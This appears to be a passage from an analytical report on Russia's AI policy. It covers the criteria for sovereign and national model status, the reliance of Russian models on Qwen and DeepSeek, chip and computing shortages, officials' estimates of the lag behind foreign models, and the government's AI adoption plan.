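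The November version sounds easier to meet. According to the news agency Prime's *Минцифры разработало документы о регулировании ИИ-моделей* (2026), the developer must itself control the model's essential characteristics and be free to train it further, even if this changes what the model does. T-Bank can do this with open weights on its own servers, and Alibaba can't switch them off. But the ministry also describes national models as "trained in Russia". T-Pro can pass if that refers to T-Bank's additional training, but no model built on Qwen's weights can pass if it includes the training that produced Qwen.

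A ministry official's remark supports the lenient reading. Roman Kuznetsov gave senators YandexGPT as an example of a national model and GigaChat as a sovereign one, Российская газета reported in July. Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the weights of a Qwen model, so a similar argument should apply to T-Pro. But the remark came four months before the draft rules and does not bind the commission.

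GigaChat is a better candidate for sovereign status. Its developer, Sber, is a state-controlled bank, so the model should pass the ownership test. Sber says it trains the model from scratch, meaning it chooses the starting values and can in principle repeat the whole process. The design is a problem, however, because Sber's own engineers describe the architecture as modelled on China's DeepSeek, and the latest version also uses a method from Qwen.

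Whether this matters depends on what counts as a foreign component. A developer who writes and trains a new model from a published design has imported an idea, as most AI developers do. Excluding models built this way would leave Russia with hardly any sovereign models, perhaps none. A strict official could still argue that Sber did not determine a characteristic that it copied, but Kuznetsov's example suggests that the ministry would reject this argument. On hardware, the law's criteria cover where the data centre is and who owns it, so foreign chips inside it would not by themselves rule GigaChat out.

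Retraining is a problem for both models because the institute tests one version, while a developer may change a model every few weeks. The rules for national models even require the freedom to make such changes. It is unclear how much a model can change before it needs another test. In August, officials and companies were still discussing when to suspend or withdraw a model's status.

### Control, capability and competition

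Kuteynikov and Popovets argue that the law does more to set up a system for supporting and controlling developers than to manage the risks of AI. The government is fairly open about wanting control. Putin said in November that a model trained on "alien values" passes them on to people without their noticing, and that Russia must control the behaviour of its own foundation models. The criteria fit this aim because they cover a developer's owners, the location of its servers, the origin of its model and the content of the answers, but set no minimum score for reasoning, coding or accuracy. A mediocre model could meet all of them and then face little competition in a reserved field.

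The law's defenders can fairly reply that the status is voluntary and that a company can build and sell a large model without it. The state pays for the tests, and the copyright exception and access to state data should help developers make better models. The law is also milder than the March draft, because the government dropped the most restrictive parts after people criticised them.

But the system is less voluntary once the government reserves part of the market. Shadaev wants models with a status to have priority in education, health care, public administration and critical infrastructure, according to the magazine Profile. A developer that stays outside the system would risk losing some of the country's largest customers. The support also does little about the shortage of computing power, which probably holds Russian developers back more than copyright does. Kuteynikov and Popovets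 are right about the law's priorities, but how much capability Russia loses through those priorities depends on how many fields the government reserves.

The same decision will determine how much competition remains. Firm.One warns that developers of large models could count as dominant companies under competition law, because a new rival needs huge investment, computing power, energy and data. State support and reserved markets make this more likely for developers with a status. The antimonopoly service could then act against a developer that refused access to its data without good reason or kept rivals out. This gives customers some protection, but the service would have to act against companies that other parts of the government support.

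Shadaev says there will be enough suppliers. He told a conference on 26 November that he was sure Russia would have several sovereign models from several companies, and more national ones. When the moderator asked how many sovereign models he meant, he said it would be good to have "at least two", according to Prime's *В России будет несколько суверенных ИИ-моделей* (2026). He expects the first applicants in spring 2027.

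Two suppliers would be better than one, but it is not obvious who the second would be. Kuteynikov and Popovets name Sber, T-Bank, Yandex and MTS as the leading developers, but report that T-Bank and MTS build on Qwen and that Yandex used Qwen's weights for YandexGPT 5 Pro. Unless T-Bank, Yandex or MTS submits a model it has trained from scratch, or a smaller company finds the money to train one, Sber could be the only supplier wherever the government insists on a sovereign model.

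## Computing power, Russian models and what Shadaev says about AI

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which Russia can't make, and it can't openly buy the best ones. The United States restricted chip exports to Russia on 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI training, stopped selling to Russia in March 2022 and closed its operations there that October.

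### Chips and data centres

Yandex and Sber had bought hardware before the restrictions. In 2021 three Yandex supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips entered the world rankings, and Sber built a smaller machine with the same chip.

Newer chips have reached Russia through third countries. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing trade data, that an Indian pharmaceuticals company had shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Each such server holds eight top-end Nvidia or AMD chips. If all the servers were full, these shipments contained nearly 8,900 chips, more than twice the number in Yandex's three machines.

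Chinese chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series, are the obvious alternative. But Chinese AI companies want them too, and developers have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

Domestic chips are much further off. Russian firms had designed processors such as Baikal and Elbrus, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made the advanced versions and stopped in 2022. These general-purpose processors were also poorly suited to training large models. Russia's first home-built lithography machine, the tool that prints circuits onto silicon, works at 350 nanometres, a level that leading chipmakers reached in the 1990s. With older foreign equipment, Russian factories can get down to about 90 nanometres. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, uses a 4-nanometre process.

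The main official figure for national computing capacity comes from the revised AI strategy, which gives 0.073 exaflops for 2022 and a target of 1 exaflop for 2030. What these figures mean depends on the precision of the calculations, because a chip can do many more low-precision operations per second than high-precision ones. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, Yandex's three machines alone would already exceed the 2030 target, so the strategy's figures presumably use 64-bit precision, the standard for scientific computing.

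On that basis, the target for the whole country equals about 15,000 H100s. Elon Musk's company xAI had about 100,000 in a single data centre in 2024. Russia must have more computing power now than in 2022, given the re-exported servers, but that power would need to have grown enormously to change this comparison.

The ministry has little direct control over any of this, since Sber and Yandex own the main machines for training language models. Shadaev said on 26 November 2026 that Russia's data centres were heavily used and that construction had to speed up even though new capacity was opening, Prime reported. His ministry plans to provide up to 10 billion roubles a year in loans and grants for AI pilot projects, but this money is not meant for buying chips. Even if all of it went on hardware, it would buy only about 450 servers a year at the price of the Indian shipment.

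### The main models and what they rest on

A company short of computing power can avoid most of the computation needed to train a model by starting from someone else's. It downloads the weights (the model's parameters) and continues training on Russian text and on examples of the tasks its customers need. Three of the four best-known Russian model families include models built this way from Alibaba's Qwen. The table shows one release from each.

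| Russian model | Developer | Released | Foreign foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotype Nano | MTS, a telecoms company | Late 2024 | Weights of Qwen2.5 (September 2024) |
| YandexGPT 5 Pro | Yandex | February 2025 | Weights of Qwen2.5, as the starting point for training |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | July 2025 | Weights of Qwen3 (April 2025) |
| GigaChat Ultra Preview | Sber | November 2025 | Design close to DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), with Sber's own weights |

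A model trained mainly on English and Chinese tends to break Russian words into many small tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. For T-Pro 2.0, T-Bank's engineers replaced tens of thousands of rarely used tokens with Cyrillic ones and trained the model to use them. This is useful, but most of the model's knowledge still comes from Alibaba's training.

Yandex has also trained a smaller model, YandexGPT 5 Lite, from scratch. It has 8 billion parameters, well above the AI law's threshold of 1 billion, so Yandex may be able to seek sovereign status without Qwen. It is unclear whether a ministry or a hospital would want a model this small.

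GigaChat is the most ambitious of the four. The Ultra version has 702 billion parameters but uses about 36 billion for any one token, because the network is divided into "experts" and sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 works the same way, with 671 billion parameters and 37 billion used per token. Few other Russian companies could afford to train a model of this size from scratch.

Russian developers often cite MERA, a set of Russian-language tests of knowledge, reasoning, ethics and other areas. When Sber launched GigaChat 2 Max in March 2025, it advertised the model as first on MERA. However, Sber researchers helped create the tests, and foreign developers have released several generations of models since the launch. A high rank on Russian-language tests is also weak evidence that a model can do long programming jobs, where the leading models have improved quickly.

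### Shadaev on jobs, adoption and the gap

At the Data Fusion forum in Moscow in April 2025, Shadaev said, "I believe that half of the officials can definitely be replaced." He thought the share could be higher in some cases, according to www1.ru's *Artificial intelligence can reduce the number of officials in Russia by 50%*. But he thought AI could not fully replace doctors and teachers, though it could take over their routine tasks.

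This is a natural view for someone who has spent his career moving paperwork online. Much official work consists of checking forms against databases, which software can do. But the national strategy forbids leaving morally responsible choices to AI, so an agency that cut half its staff would still need people to make those choices and answer for them.

By November 2026 Shadaev was talking mostly about adoption. CNews (2026) reported that he told a forum on 12 November that 90% of Russian companies that develop software were already actively using generative AI. The magazine Profile quoted him as seeing "superdynamics" in the use of AI to write software. It also reported the ministry's estimate that large Russian models were 6 to 12 months behind foreign ones. The 90% figure is the ministry's own, and "actively using" is a loose measure, so a company where a few programmers ask a chatbot for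 help may count the same as one where AI writes most of the code.

Shadaev also announced that his ministry, which runs the register of Russian software, will not restrict products that companies wrote with generative AI, even if they used foreign language models. A place on the register makes it easier to sell to state bodies and brings tax advantages. According to CNews, there had been no flood of applications for such products so far. The ministry is considering incentives for companies to use domestic models instead.

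A ban could have hurt much of the industry and would have been hard to enforce, because finished code rarely shows which model helped write it. Still, it is rather odd under a policy of technological independence that a Russian company can use an American model to write a program, which the state can then buy as a replacement for American software.

On 25 November Shadaev said that Russia and China had long experience developing their own sovereign language models adapted to spiritual and moral values, Prime reported. He was using "sovereign" in a general sense, since no Russian model yet has the legal status of a "sovereign" model.

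The next day, at the TAdviser SummIT conference, he set out three tasks. The first was the mass adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision, "because the economy is becoming agentic". He also wanted small and medium-sized firms to use AI, and said they needed simple services that were already set up well. The second task was to build more infrastructure.

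The third task was security. According to Prime, he said that "virtually nobody is protected", so organisations had to design their systems to contain an attack and recover quickly. This advice would apply to any cyberattack, but it does not address the possibility that an AI agent does something its owner did not want, which becomes more relevant if every small business is to have one.

### Is Russia only months behind?

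At the same conference, Shadaev said Russian models met the market's expectations for basic functions but were 6 to 8 months behind the leading models, Prime reported. The estimate two weeks earlier was 6 to 12 months. The narrower estimate is surprising, because one would expect a comparison with the most advanced models to show a larger gap.

Release dates offer a rough check on the six-month estimate. YandexGPT 5 Pro appeared five months after the Qwen model it started from, and T-Pro 2.0 less than three months after Qwen3. GigaChat Ultra followed DeepSeek-V3 by eleven months. But these are delays behind Chinese models, and the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leading American ones. When the two delays are added, six months seems optimistic and a lag closer to a year seems more plausible. The method is crude because a developer can improve on the model it starts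 from, or fail to match a design it copies.

The gap must also vary with the task. A Russian model may summarise a letter about as well as any other, which fits Shadaev's remark about basic functions, but it may be much further behind as an agent that has to work for hours without losing track of its task. This matters for his plans because he wants agents everywhere, and agents depend on the abilities in which weaker models fall short.

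Executives at Sber and Yandex sound less confident than the minister. At a cybersecurity conference in September 2026, Sber's head, Herman Gref, said that developing Russian AI was very difficult in current conditions, and Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, agreed. The radio station Business FM reported their remarks as an admission that Russia lagged behind China and the United States.

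*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) goes further, calling GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market and especially the state sector. Kiselev, an economist writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explains this mainly by politics, saying that entrepreneurs need secure property and independent courts, and that without them the most successful founders build their companies abroad. His main example is Nebius, a Dutch-based company set up by Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, which has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power. He argues that no Russia-based company could win such a deal, because of sanctions and because no global corporation would let Russian agencies access its data.

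He also points out that Russia's spending on research as a share of GDP has barely changed since 2010. He writes that sanctions in Iran at first helped local technology companies, until members of the elite took them over.

Kiselev's argument explains well why Russia has no company like OpenAI, but it works less well as a general law. He writes that regimes in which a small circle holds all the power are "destined for technological stagnation", yet he also names DeepSeek, from one-party China, among the models transforming the world economy. China has a huge market, far more computing power than Russia and many competing developers, so Russia's problem may have as much to do with size and isolation as with its political system.

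Shadaev and Kiselev could both be right, because a country can stay within a year of the leaders without competing to lead. As long as Alibaba keeps publishing its weights, T-Bank can follow a few months behind at a small fraction of the cost. If Alibaba stopped, the gap would probably grow, and its size would depend on how much training Russian companies could do on their own chips.

### The national plan and Putin's speech

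The government has responded by putting more weight on using AI. On Putin's instructions, it has been preparing a national plan for AI adoption. On 30 September 2026 the government's AI subcommittee considered the plan's indicators for 2027 to 2030, each with target values and named officials responsible for it. Deputy Prime Minister Grigorenko said this would let the government judge the actual effect of AI instead of counting the tools developed, according to Российская газета.

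On 8 October Grigorenko said that the plan had about 170 measures and that he expected it to be adopted within a month. He said it had to be adopted that year because officials were already drawing up budgets around it, the state news site Vesti reported. On 24 November Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin still called the plan a draft, according to Vesti.

Mishustin could point to some progress. Delivery robots had completed more than two million orders, and driverless lorries had covered over 20 million kilometres in four years, the radio station Говорит Москва reported. Sales of AI development and adoption services had tripled between 2022 and 2025, to almost 37 billion roubles, according to a column by the politician Mikhail Delyagin about the same meeting. That is more than halfway to the strategy's target for 2030, but it is only about $450 million, which is very little for a country of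 Russia's size.

Delyagin also quotes Mishustin as saying that Russia has the "full technological chain" for large generative models, even without borrowing open components. GigaChat gives some support for this claim if the chain runs from training data to finished model, but the claim doesn't hold if the chain includes the chips.

Putin argued for adopting AI on 26 November at AI Journey, Sber's annual conference. He said that having the latest generation of AI does not guarantee technological superiority, and that people and AI have to work together well. He added that the most advanced models need ever larger computing centres, that their commercial success is probably not guaranteed, and that banks lending to such projects are taking a risk. *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), from the state news agency Sputnik, summarises the speech.

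Putin proposed updating the national AI strategy to run until 2036 and approving a national action plan. Management, production, the economy and social services would all have to change so that people and autonomous systems could work together, according to Балакирев (2026), in *Путин предложил обновить стратегию РФ по ИИ, рассчитанную до 2036 года*. The state agency RIA Novosti reported that Putin described AI agents as tools that already plan their work, use other devices and correct their own mistakes.

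He said Russia must control how its own models behave and avoid a situation in which somebody "presses a button" and everything stops, and he did not suggest relying on foreign technology. He called for data centres and better power grids, and ordered the development of large and small nuclear plants to supply AI. He acknowledged a serious rise in AI incidents worldwide and said AI could become a more powerful weapon. But he opposed excessive prohibitions, saying that blocking the technology would not work, Sputnik reported.

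There is a good argument for putting adoption first. A factory gains more from using a year-old model to cut defects than from owning the newest model and having no use for it. Russia also can't outspend the American companies, so the money it would take to try to match them might do more good elsewhere.

But adoption needs computing power too. Every request to a model uses chips, and an agent may make hundreds of requests to finish one job. If millions of small firms start using agents, as Shadaev wants, they will compete with developers for data centres that he says are already heavily used. Russia has electricity and can build more power stations, but nuclear plants take years to build and won't relieve the shortage of chips.
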